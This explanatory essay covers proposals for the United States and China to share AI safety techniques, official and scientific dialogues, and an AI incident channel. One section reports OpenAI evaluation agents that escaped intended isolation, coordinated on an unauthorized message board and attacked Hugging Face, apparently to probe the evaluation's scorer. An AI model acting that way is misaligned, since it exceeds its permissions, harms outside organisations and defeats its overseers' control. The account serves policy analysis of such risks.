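# Sharing AI safety techniques between rival states

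## Why a rival's unsafe AI is feared, and what could be shared

One proposal in AI governance and international security is that rival states share AI safety techniques. A government or company that found a way to make advanced AI systems safer would give the method to a competitor abroad, while the two sides kept competing over the technology itself. Most of the discussion concerns the United States and China. The proposal's premise is that an accident with a very capable AI system might harm people outside the country that built it, so each state has an interest in how carefully the other works.

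Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Loss of control occurs when a system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. A safety technique is any method for finding, preventing or limiting dangerous behaviour in an AI system, including alignment training, testing and monitoring. A state has a preventive motive when it sees reason to act against a rival now because it expects the rival's project to become more dangerous later. For example, a government may worry about what a foreign laboratory could build in two years. Pre-emption is a response to an attack that a state believes is imminent.

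### Who builds the most advanced systems

American companies, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models. In China, large technology groups such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance compete with smaller developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models) and Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI (maker of the GLM models).

Most estimates put Chinese models about half a year behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14, in data through December 2025. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from late 2026, gives six and a half months. The US government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a similar lag in its own tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model, released in June 2026, about level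 overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The lag in hacking skill was shorter, at about four months.

For part of 2026 the gap looked smaller than this. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed, though in April CAISI had put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models 3 per cent behind on LiveBench, a public test suite where DeepSeek had scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

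Public rankings are a weak basis for such a conclusion. CAISI, the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found DeepSeek's V4 roughly on par with leading American models on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, but behind them on a suite CAISI had fixed in advance. Kimi K3 also did worse under closer testing. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in an attack on a simulated corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

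By late November 2026 the gap between American and Chinese models seemed to be growing again. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A recent change in the index's method accounts for a little of that difference. The same article cites an Epoch AI estimate of a six to seven month gap between two slightly older models and suggests the gap could reach nine months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, citing unnamed sources, attributes the Chinese slowdown to two American measures. Since 19 November a US rule has restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad, and American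 developers have become better at blocking distillation, the practice of training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

The best current estimate of the American lead over China in AI is six to seven months, and it may be growing. The estimate covers models that outside testers could access, and the gap between unreleased models may be larger. If it is roughly right, American developers will usually encounter a new kind of dangerous behaviour first, and will have about half a year to find a remedy before a Chinese system of similar ability exists. For now, the United States is therefore more likely to give safety techniques than to receive them. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, warns against relying on this in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), where he calls the American lead in tests and safeguards far from guaranteed.

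### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest case so far of AI systems exceeding their permissions and crossing from one organization into another happened within the American AI industry. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run, test and alter. The platform was attacked from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, programs that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps. OpenAI then moved to contain them, and gave its account in August in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

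METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated separately in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). The agents had been taking part in an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, in this case involving hacking. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

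By the definition above, this was a partial loss of control. The agents did something OpenAI had not intended, but OpenAI could still act against them once it knew. It did not find out until nine days after the attack began. Both companies are subject to American courts and could settle the matter between themselves. If the agents had instead broken into a Chinese bank or power company, officials in Beijing would have faced a three-day attack from American machines, and until a week after it ended, no one in the United States could have told them it was an accident.

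The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* counts the attack among the incidents that have made calls for independent safety evaluations and common standards more urgent. The attack also reminds Chinese readers that unsafe AI can come from their rival, the United States.

### Fear of escape, fear of dominance

A state can fear that a rival's AI system may escape its developers' control and do damage abroad. It can also fear that the system may work as intended and give the rival a decisive military or economic advantage. These fears often appear in the same speech or essay, but they call for different remedies.

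Sheehan expresses the fear of escape when he writes of AI catastrophes that could spill across borders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expressed the fear of dominance in a September 2026 essay. He called for a slowdown in the interest of safety but also, The Straits Times reported, described a Chinese lead in AI as a "grave danger for the US and the world". George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told the newspaper that China, for its part, sees an American "zero sum" mindset, a wish to widen the gap, as the main problem between the two countries.

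Sharing safety techniques directly addresses the fear of escape. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) give the example of a technique that reliably lowers the risk of an AI system copying and improving itself without human approval. They argue that a state could share it if it reduces the risk to everyone and reveals nothing commercially or militarily sensitive. Sharing such a technique does not directly address the fear of dominance, and it may do harm. An aligned system pursues what its developers intend, so if they work for a hostile government, alignment makes the system serve that government more reliably.

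Sheehan argues that without information about each other's tests and guardrails, leaders in both countries will assume that the other side is sacrificing safety in a reckless race. Talking about safety methods could correct that assumption where it is wrong, but it could also confirm it.

A state that acts on a preventive motive has several means at its disposal, and the history of nuclear programmes supplies precedents. Sabotage of an AI project could mean an insider who corrupts training data, or damage to a data centre's power supply or cooling. A cyberattack can have physical effects too: the Stuxnet program, which researchers discovered in 2010 and widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. At the far end stands a military strike of the kind that Israel carried out in 1981 against Iraq's Osirak reactor. (What would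 lead a government to choose any of these depends on how it weighs the danger of waiting against the danger of war.)

A state that wanted to stop a Chinese AI training run by force might have to attack a data center in a third country, possibly one of its own allies. According to 80,000 Hours, most of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad is in Southeast Asia, mainly in Malaysia and Singapore, and ByteDance runs a cluster of advanced chips in Norway.

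### What a state could share

Rival states could share incident warnings, written procedures, evaluations, software tools, training methods, and access to models or staff, listed here from least to most revealing. The order is rough, since a secret evaluation can reveal more than a public software tool.

A state can warn its rival that something has gone wrong without explaining how its own systems work. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington had proposed a notification system to Beijing for AI incidents that could threaten national security. The proposal came alongside a new official dialogue on AI. Bessent did not explain how the system would operate. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that such a system would require the two sides to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other first. Agreed contact points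 would help them establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. In the Hugging Face case, however, a warning could not have gone out before 20 July, because the developer did not yet know about the incident.

Written procedures set out who tests a model, when, and what must happen after a bad result. China's regulators require developers to register and test models, and experts from industry, universities and government write the technical standards. Sheehan thinks the United States could learn from parts of this system, though he rejects its controls on speech.

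The content of an evaluation can itself be sensitive. CAISI tests how readily models answer a private set of sensitive biological questions. Giving those questions to a rival would show which biological knowledge American officials consider dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues say that cooperating on tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities could leak national-security information. Sheehan raises the further problem that, in some areas, working out how to test for a dangerous ability comes close to working out how to build it.

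Software tools include practical details that written procedures leave out. One example is Inspect, the British institute's program for running evaluations. CAISI used it to rebuild ExploitBench, a public benchmark that measures how far a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A laboratory that receives both the tool and the test can run the test the same way and compare results.

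Training methods reveal even more, because they change the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then trains the first model to produce answers that score well on that prediction. The method can teach a model to refuse harmful requests. It also makes a model better at following instructions in general, and Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a safety technique that improves performance. Capability spillover is the gain in what a rival's AI can do that comes with a shared safety technique.

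Access to models or staff comes last. UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with closed American models whose system-level safeguards were off, a configuration the public cannot use. Such access lets a tester see a system's full strength. Between rivals, it would also create openings for harm, such as a backdoor into jointly built infrastructure.

The United States already gets this last item from China without any agreement. Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, so CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers. Chinese testers cannot do the same with the leading American models, which are closed. But published weights let outsiders examine only finished models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in their developer's internal testing, where no foreign government could have examined them.

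### Coordination and collaboration

How much a state reveals also depends on how the two sides work together. Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation into coordination, in which the parties acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals and then pursue them independently and in parallel, and collaboration, in which they pursue a shared goal jointly. They class the Seoul Ministerial Statement as coordination because ministers from 27 nations and the European Union affirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards beneficial uses but did not commit to a joint effort. A joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes counts as collaboration.

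Two governments that only coordinate can agree to test for loss of control, with each testing its own models at home using its own staff. They reveal little this way, but neither learns much about how well the other does the testing. Collaborating would teach both governments more but also require them to reveal more. The American and Chinese governments have rarely collaborated, though academics in the two countries do so routinely. Since 2017, researchers in China have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American researchers.

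Giving a rival a finished method does not quite fit either definition, since one party does the work and the other receives it. Bucknall and colleagues still treat it as a form of cooperation, available to a leader who benefits from the rival's safety. They cite the precedent of the permissive action link, a coded lock that blocks unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared its basic design with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. This was possible partly because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. A training method may be harder to share without revealing sensitive information than an incident warning, which easily meets that condition.

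## Talks between American and Chinese scientists and officials

The American and Chinese governments have formally agreed to exchange only one of these items, incident warnings, and they reached that agreement only in September 2026. Since 2023, scientists from the two countries have signed joint statements, drawn up shared lists of risks and research problems, and put some safety practices into common documents. Diplomats call talks between governments Track I. Track II talks are between scientists or former officials who do not speak for their governments, and Track 1.5 talks include both groups.

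### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-documented Track II channel is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum hosted the most recent meetings, and two of its staff also co-wrote the paper by Bucknall and colleagues. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* records four meetings, each of which ended in a signed statement.

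The first meeting took place on 31 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, just before Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its statement called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance.

The scientists made more specific proposals in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) urged governments to enforce limits on AI development through domestic regulation and international collaboration. The scientists wanted to prohibit systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. They took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company chiefs on the second day. The organisers reported enthusiasm from the officials but did not mention any commitment.

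Scientists at the third meeting, in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024, called AI safety a "global public good". They asked for international agreements and institutions to prepare for AI emergencies. They also wanted more money for safety research and for work on verification, which means checking a claim about an AI system without relying on the word of the party that makes it. Finally, they asked for a "safety assurance framework". Under the framework described in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their own national authorities that a system will not cross the Beijing red lines. An international body could later set standards for checking how each country applies the framework, and countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance. The scientists presented these proposals to policymakers including Mary Robinson,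 a former president of Ireland.

Scientists met for the fourth time in Shanghai, from 22 to 25 July 2025, around the time of China's annual World AI Conference. They discussed deception by AI systems and warned in a statement that some systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures. They asked governments to require safety evaluations and monitoring before and after release. They also called for red lines that outsiders can verify, an international body to coordinate the verification, and research on systems that are safe by design. Participants again presented the statement to Chinese officials and company executives. *World AI Conference Recap*, from a newsletter on AI safety in China, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the signatories, also discussed AI safety in private meetings during his visit.

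IDAIS announced a fifth meeting for early 2026, but no account of it seems to have appeared, so the Shanghai meeting is the latest with a known result.

Few employees of leading AI developers have signed the IDAIS statements. At the first meeting, nobody signed as an employee of one. In Beijing, the signatories included Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. IDAIS lists no other signatory from the staff of a leading American developer at any of the four meetings, and it lists nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or DeepSeek. The statements therefore mostly express the views of academics, though senior officials, especially in China, will listen to some of them.

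### Security experts, companies and go-betweens

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held a Track II dialogue on AI and international security since 2019. Such groups keep much of their work private. Xiao (2026), of the Tsinghua centre, writes in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that Track II dialogues have "continued quietly" despite tension between the two governments. They cover topics including loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological risks, confidence-building measures and the meaning of terms. Xiao does not name any test, tool or training method that the two sides have shared.

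Xiao claims that the talks reduce misunderstanding. As AI systems become more autonomous and harder to interpret, a government may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack, and that doubt could be dangerous in a crisis. Experts who have already compared their definitions of "loss of control" may at least understand each other's explanations. This benefit is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it in a crisis.

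In 2023, staff of AI companies, including the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, met privately with Chinese experts in Geneva to discuss AI risks. The meetings became public only through press reports in early 2024. The participants had published no statement, so outsiders have little basis for judging what they exchanged or whether any company acted on it.

Unofficial contacts have more visibly helped prepare official ones. In the Reuters report *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, Chen (2026) describes Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, as an important go-between. Mundie co-chairs an unofficial American-Chinese dialogue on AI, and he sounded out Chinese counterparts on American proposals before the government talks of September 2026. Participants at a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in late August also discussed limits on AI, according to one of them, the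 former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd.

### Shared reports and joint papers

Experts record much of their agreement in reports they write together. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they create and how to make them safer. The countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned the series. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel. China backed this edition and the United States declined to, according to *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), a newsletter post that attacks the American decision.

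The report has given Chinese experts an international source to cite. Xiao relies on it to argue that Washington and Beijing should pay particular attention to cyberattacks and biological misuse. A shared list of risks can let the two sides discuss what to do about a danger without first arguing about whether it exists.

Singapore has hosted two meetings that went into more technical detail. After the first, in April 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore Conference on AI, 2025) set out the research areas that participants considered most important. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) updated the list after the second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed in a personal capacity, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta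 and Microsoft, and of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. The list of contributors includes no one from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai, which are among the most important Chinese developers.

The 2026 edition has a companion report on AI agents, which draws on developers' accounts of how they keep agents safe and groups these practices under ten principles. Least privilege, for instance, means giving an agent access only to what its task requires, and interruptibility means a person can stop an agent while it is running. The companion report also compares how the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union approach each principle.

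This is the closest any public channel has come to an exchange of safety practice between American and Chinese developers. But the executive summary credits "leading model and agent developers" without saying which company supplied what, and a company will put into a public report only what it is willing to show all its competitors.

Academics exchange methods more directly, by writing papers together. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China replaced Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner. Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their figures do not cover the years when presidents began to discuss AI safety. A large majority of American safety research has no foreign co-author, and a count of papers cannot show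 whether any developer used the methods in them.

Bucknall and colleagues' main example of a technique that came out of such ties in industry concerns capability. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998. In 2015 a team there under Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, which let information skip over layers and so make much deeper neural networks trainable. The design greatly advanced the field worldwide. No safety technique from a joint American-Chinese laboratory has had comparable influence.

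Sanctions have begun to disrupt academic exchanges between the two countries. CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance* reports that the China Association for Science and Technology and several other Chinese bodies boycotted the 2026 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers had refused papers from certain Chinese scholars because of American sanctions, and barred them from reviewing.

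### Government talks from 2023 to May 2026

Official talks on AI began under President Joe Biden, who discussed the subject with Xi Jinping in San Francisco in November 2023. Their envoys met behind closed doors in Geneva in May 2024. Keaten and Chan's *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* gives the two sides' differing accounts of that meeting. The American side described a "candid and constructive" exchange on safety and risk management, in which its envoys raised concerns about the misuse of AI by China and others. Beijing emphasised that its representatives had protested against American "restrictions and pressure" on Chinese AI.

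Bucknall and colleagues note that the two governments planned further rounds of talks. Chen describes the talks of September 2026, more than two years later, as the first official ones solely about AI since Donald Trump returned to office.

Biden and Xi did reach one agreement in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues read the agreement as also ruling out the integration of AI into nuclear command and control. In their terms this was coordination, since each government accepted a rule for its own forces without having to show the other how its systems work.

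Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He and Xi agreed there to open government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). China made the agreement public first. An article on the site of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, cites a Chinese spokesman and notes that the White House had not yet confirmed it. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credited the visit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two countries.

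The Trump administration showed less interest in larger forums. In July it sent a White House science adviser to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, she spoke mainly about adoption, economic growth and liberty. American officials evidently preferred any talks with China about AI safety to be private and one to one.

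### The September summit and the incident channel

According to Chen's sources, Washington wanted to use the September talks to discuss how to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks. It had suggested that laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. It also wanted to complain about distillation, which American officials regard as theft. Chinese officials saw the talks as one of the main results they wanted from the coming summit, and they worried that the United States might not regulate its most advanced models enough.

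Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met his Chinese counterpart in New York a few days before the summit, mainly to discuss AI. L.A. Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) reports that Bessent announced a dialogue, proposed the notification system and said he wanted a shared view of "common goals, and common threats". At the White House on 24 September, Xi put AI first among the subjects to discuss and called for it to remain under human control. Trump had already written on social media that he would leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that the Department of Justice was a sufficient guardrail.

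The two governments then published almost matching texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing called it the AI Dialogue. The White House promised the next exchange "by November", while Beijing promised it "in November".

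Neither text commits anyone to share a safety technique. The governments also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what a notice would contain (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, an advisory firm, told the American broadcaster VOA that before the channel could work, each government would have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other and assign technical staff to the job. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA he expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

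The Hugging Face attack would have met Triolo's threshold if the victim had been Chinese, but perhaps not Chan's, since nobody has reported physical harm from it. Triolo's point about domestic reporting matters even more than the choice of threshold, because a government can only report incidents it knows about. Without a duty to report, the American government might have learned of the attack even later than OpenAI did.

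As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the channel is operating. Bessent described its purpose on 10 November, but VOA noted that he did not say whether it was working yet. No later announcement appears to have settled the question.

### Bessent's testing plan and the Shenzhen meeting

In the same speech, given to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, Bessent made the most substantial official proposal so far. He said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the dialogue was to advance at the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week.

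In such an exchange, officials could describe who tests a model and at what stage, which would reveal little. They could also compare the tests themselves. American practice was still partly unsettled in September, when Chen reported that Washington had set up voluntary cybersecurity reviews of new models but had not published the criteria. Chinese officials who asked how the United States decides a model is safe enough to release might not have received a complete answer.

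Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent gave the main account of the result in a CNBC interview the next day. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The report mentions neither the exchange of testing practices nor the incident channel. It is not publicly known whether the dialogue itself met in Shenzhen.

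The military understanding goes further than the 2024 agreement because it covers more than nuclear weapons. But the evidence for it is Bessent's word, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes an account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's description but much vaguer. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

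Trump described something broader to NBC, saying that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have safeguards on AI, at least on a minimal basis. HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* reports the remark and credits Reuters. Trump called the technology "SI", a term that was new in September, so he was almost certainly describing the Shenzhen visit and not the one in May. When asked what a minimal basis meant, he said they had not gone into definitions. His tone had changed since his September post, but the remark commits neither government to anything.

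The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What has changed hands

The table lists what the public record shows the two sides have exchanged and what they have only promised, starting with the items that reveal least.

| | Exchanged so far | Promised |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | Four statements by scientists; the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons; an unwritten understanding on military AI | More meetings |
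| Risk lists | The International AI Safety Report and two editions of the Singapore Consensus, all by experts | An official exchange of views on risks and benefits |
| Incident warnings | None known | A channel between the governments |
| Testing practice | Developers' general accounts of how they manage AI agents | An exchange between officials on tests before release |
| Training methods | What researchers publish openly, sometimes as co-authors | Nothing |

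The governments have promised the most and delivered the least on incident warnings and testing practice. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the present relationship allows. VOA reports that he said at a panel discussion hosted by the Council that China is close enough to the American lead to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. If he is right, the promises about testing may go unfulfilled for some time. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic aim is just to begin a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

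The talks have had some effect on governments. Mundie's exploratory talks contributed directly to an official negotiation, and the IDAIS scientists twice presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials.

Evidence that any talk changed a laboratory's practice is much harder to find. IDAIS's own history lists participants, statements and briefings, but no change in how any company trains or tests its models. Signatures did not obviously hold companies back either. Zhang Peng signed the Beijing call to prohibit AI systems that enable cyberattacks. Two years later his company, Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be only about four months behind American models in hacking skill. That result does not prove that the model crosses the red line, but Zhipu AI plainly kept developing in that direction. Its competitors did too. Chen reports that several Chinese firms have unveiled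 products they compare to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose capacity for cyberattacks worries officials in Washington.

The more recent Singapore exchange took place in May. An OpenAI researcher contributed to the 2026 reports, which recommend strict limits on what an agent can reach. In July, OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents broke into Hugging Face. Two months is a short time for a company to change its practice, so the attack does not show that the exchange was useless. But Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt them and are held accountable when they do not. If they are right, a laboratory can know a safety method, and even help recommend it, without using it reliably.

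## Three positions: share widely, share selectively, withhold

Some analysts want American and Chinese researchers to share AI safety work widely, through publication, pooled data and joint tests. Others would share only work that reveals little about how to build a stronger model. A third group thinks the United States should withhold anything that could help China catch up. Most people in this debate are American, because American developers are ahead and have more to share. But China would also have to accept the offer, and Chinese officials have reasons to refuse.

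### Share widely

Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, distinguishes AI failures that stay within one country from those that cross borders. Daniel Castro, a vice-president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, wrote the article for the state-owned newspaper China Daily. He argues that if a self-driving car malfunctions in Shenzhen or San Francisco, the damage is local and can be dealt with by local regulation and liability law, but a model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack endangers people everywhere.

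The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 had already called AI safety a global public good. Together, the two arguments run as follows:

1. Some failures of advanced AI would harm people far outside the country that built the system.
2. Each country therefore gains when the other finds and fixes dangerous behaviour in its own systems.
3. One laboratory can use a safety method without leaving any less of it for others.
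4. Both countries already pay for this research, so if they work apart they pay twice and miss problems that the other side has found.
5. Scientists can do this work together without trusting each other's governments or living under the same laws.

Conclusion: the two countries should share safety research and data while they go on competing over capability.

Strictly, a public good is also something nobody can be kept from using. A safety method meets that condition only if it is published. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes publication as central to Anthropic's strategy because other companies can adopt the safety innovations it publishes. He was writing about competition within the industry, but Chinese developers can also read Anthropic's published research.

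Castro would start with a shared record of incidents. If a model wrote malicious code, for example, researchers would document what happened and circulate the report through technical channels. Both sides could then compare how their systems fail and see which tests are missing. He also proposes joint red-team exercises, in which researchers look for ways to misuse a model. Academic or multilateral bodies would run these exercises, with strict protection for intellectual property. Later work could cover how to prevent people from altering models to bypass safeguards, identify leaked models, and check the security of the computers that host models.

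Protection against alteration matters most for open-weight models, which most leading Chinese developers release. According to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, roughly 70 per cent of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese base models. An American laboratory that found a way to make safeguards harder to remove would do more good by giving it to Alibaba than by keeping it for its own closed models.

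Others in Washington share Castro's position. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to use their September dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* adds that experts in both countries already share a very general understanding of the harmful uses of AI and of reasonable countermeasures, including alignment techniques. If so, Chinese experts already know some of what the United States might withhold.

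Much of the case for sharing depends on the claim that each country gains when the other's systems become safer. Sharing a method brings that gain only if the recipient uses it and it reduces danger by more than it adds to the recipient's power to do harm. If a joint red team finds a way to get weapon designs out of a model, for example, the developer can use the finding to fix the model, but an attacker could use it to get the designs. Castro's protections for intellectual property would guard commercial secrets but would not prevent that misuse. He asks for "limited but deliberate cooperation" and excludes harms that stay within borders, so even he would not share everything.

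### Share selectively

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) starts from the same shared danger and recommends a narrower offer. RAND, an American research organisation, accepts that the United States may want its competitors to be safer for its own sake. But it worries that technical help would also strengthen Chinese AI, and that better safeguards might encourage China to use AI in riskier ways. Sheehan's essay for the Carnegie Endowment is more open to technical exchange, but he too would choose carefully. Their shared case is this:

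1. The United States is safer if Chinese developers can control their systems, and the reverse is also true.
2. Some methods that make AI safer also make it more capable.
3. Topics differ in how much they reveal, and a reporting procedure gives away much less than a training method.
4. Experts who already know each other will find it easier to cooperate when a serious danger appears.
5. Neither government will do much for safety unless it thinks its own security requires it.

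Conclusion: the two sides should exchange what improves safety at little cost in capability, and should start before they can agree on binding rules.

RAND said in a January 2025 commentary that avoiding technical matters altogether may be safer. It suggests comparing risk management frameworks, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and its counterpart from China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Officials could also discuss where to draw red lines, how to run a safety institute, and "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of ability. In some of these areas, the United States would be learning from China. At the time, all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while Americans were still discussing how to design such a system.

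RAND also sees value in meetings where little is exchanged. It argues that earlier contact between experts made it easier for Washington to share permissive action link technology, the coded locks for nuclear weapons, with Moscow. On this view, a dull meeting about risk frameworks can be worth holding because the participants may need each other later.

Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would keep developing AI and reduce the risks for its own reasons, whatever the other did. Beijing and Washington would make the most important decisions separately, and contacts between them would help each side make its own systems safer. He treats a binding agreement as a bonus, and he admits that the approach might be insufficient if AI becomes dangerous enough.

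He is willing to discuss technical methods if they help safety much more than capability. His example is a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, which he thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt. If such exchanges seem too risky, the two sides could instead talk about their general approach to testing.

The example is hard to apply because there is no agreed unit for safety. If "25 per cent safer" means a quarter less risk of a serious accident, and the effects of several techniques multiply, then ten such techniques would cut the risk to about 6 per cent of its original level (0.75 to the tenth power) and raise capability by about 22 per cent (1.02 to the tenth power). Most people would still call that a good trade. But a 22 per cent gain is no longer trivial, so a government that applied Sheehan's test to one technique at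 a time could approve a total it would have rejected. Real techniques also overlap, so both the reduction in risk and the gain in capability would be smaller.

RAND and Sheehan disagree about sharing tests for dangerous capabilities. Sheehan thinks that sharing ways to detect whether a model can discover a new pathogen or evade human control could be among the most valuable results of the talks. RAND warns that a developer could use a test of hacking skill to train that skill into a model. This disagreement applies to Bessent's plan for the two sides to compare how they test models.

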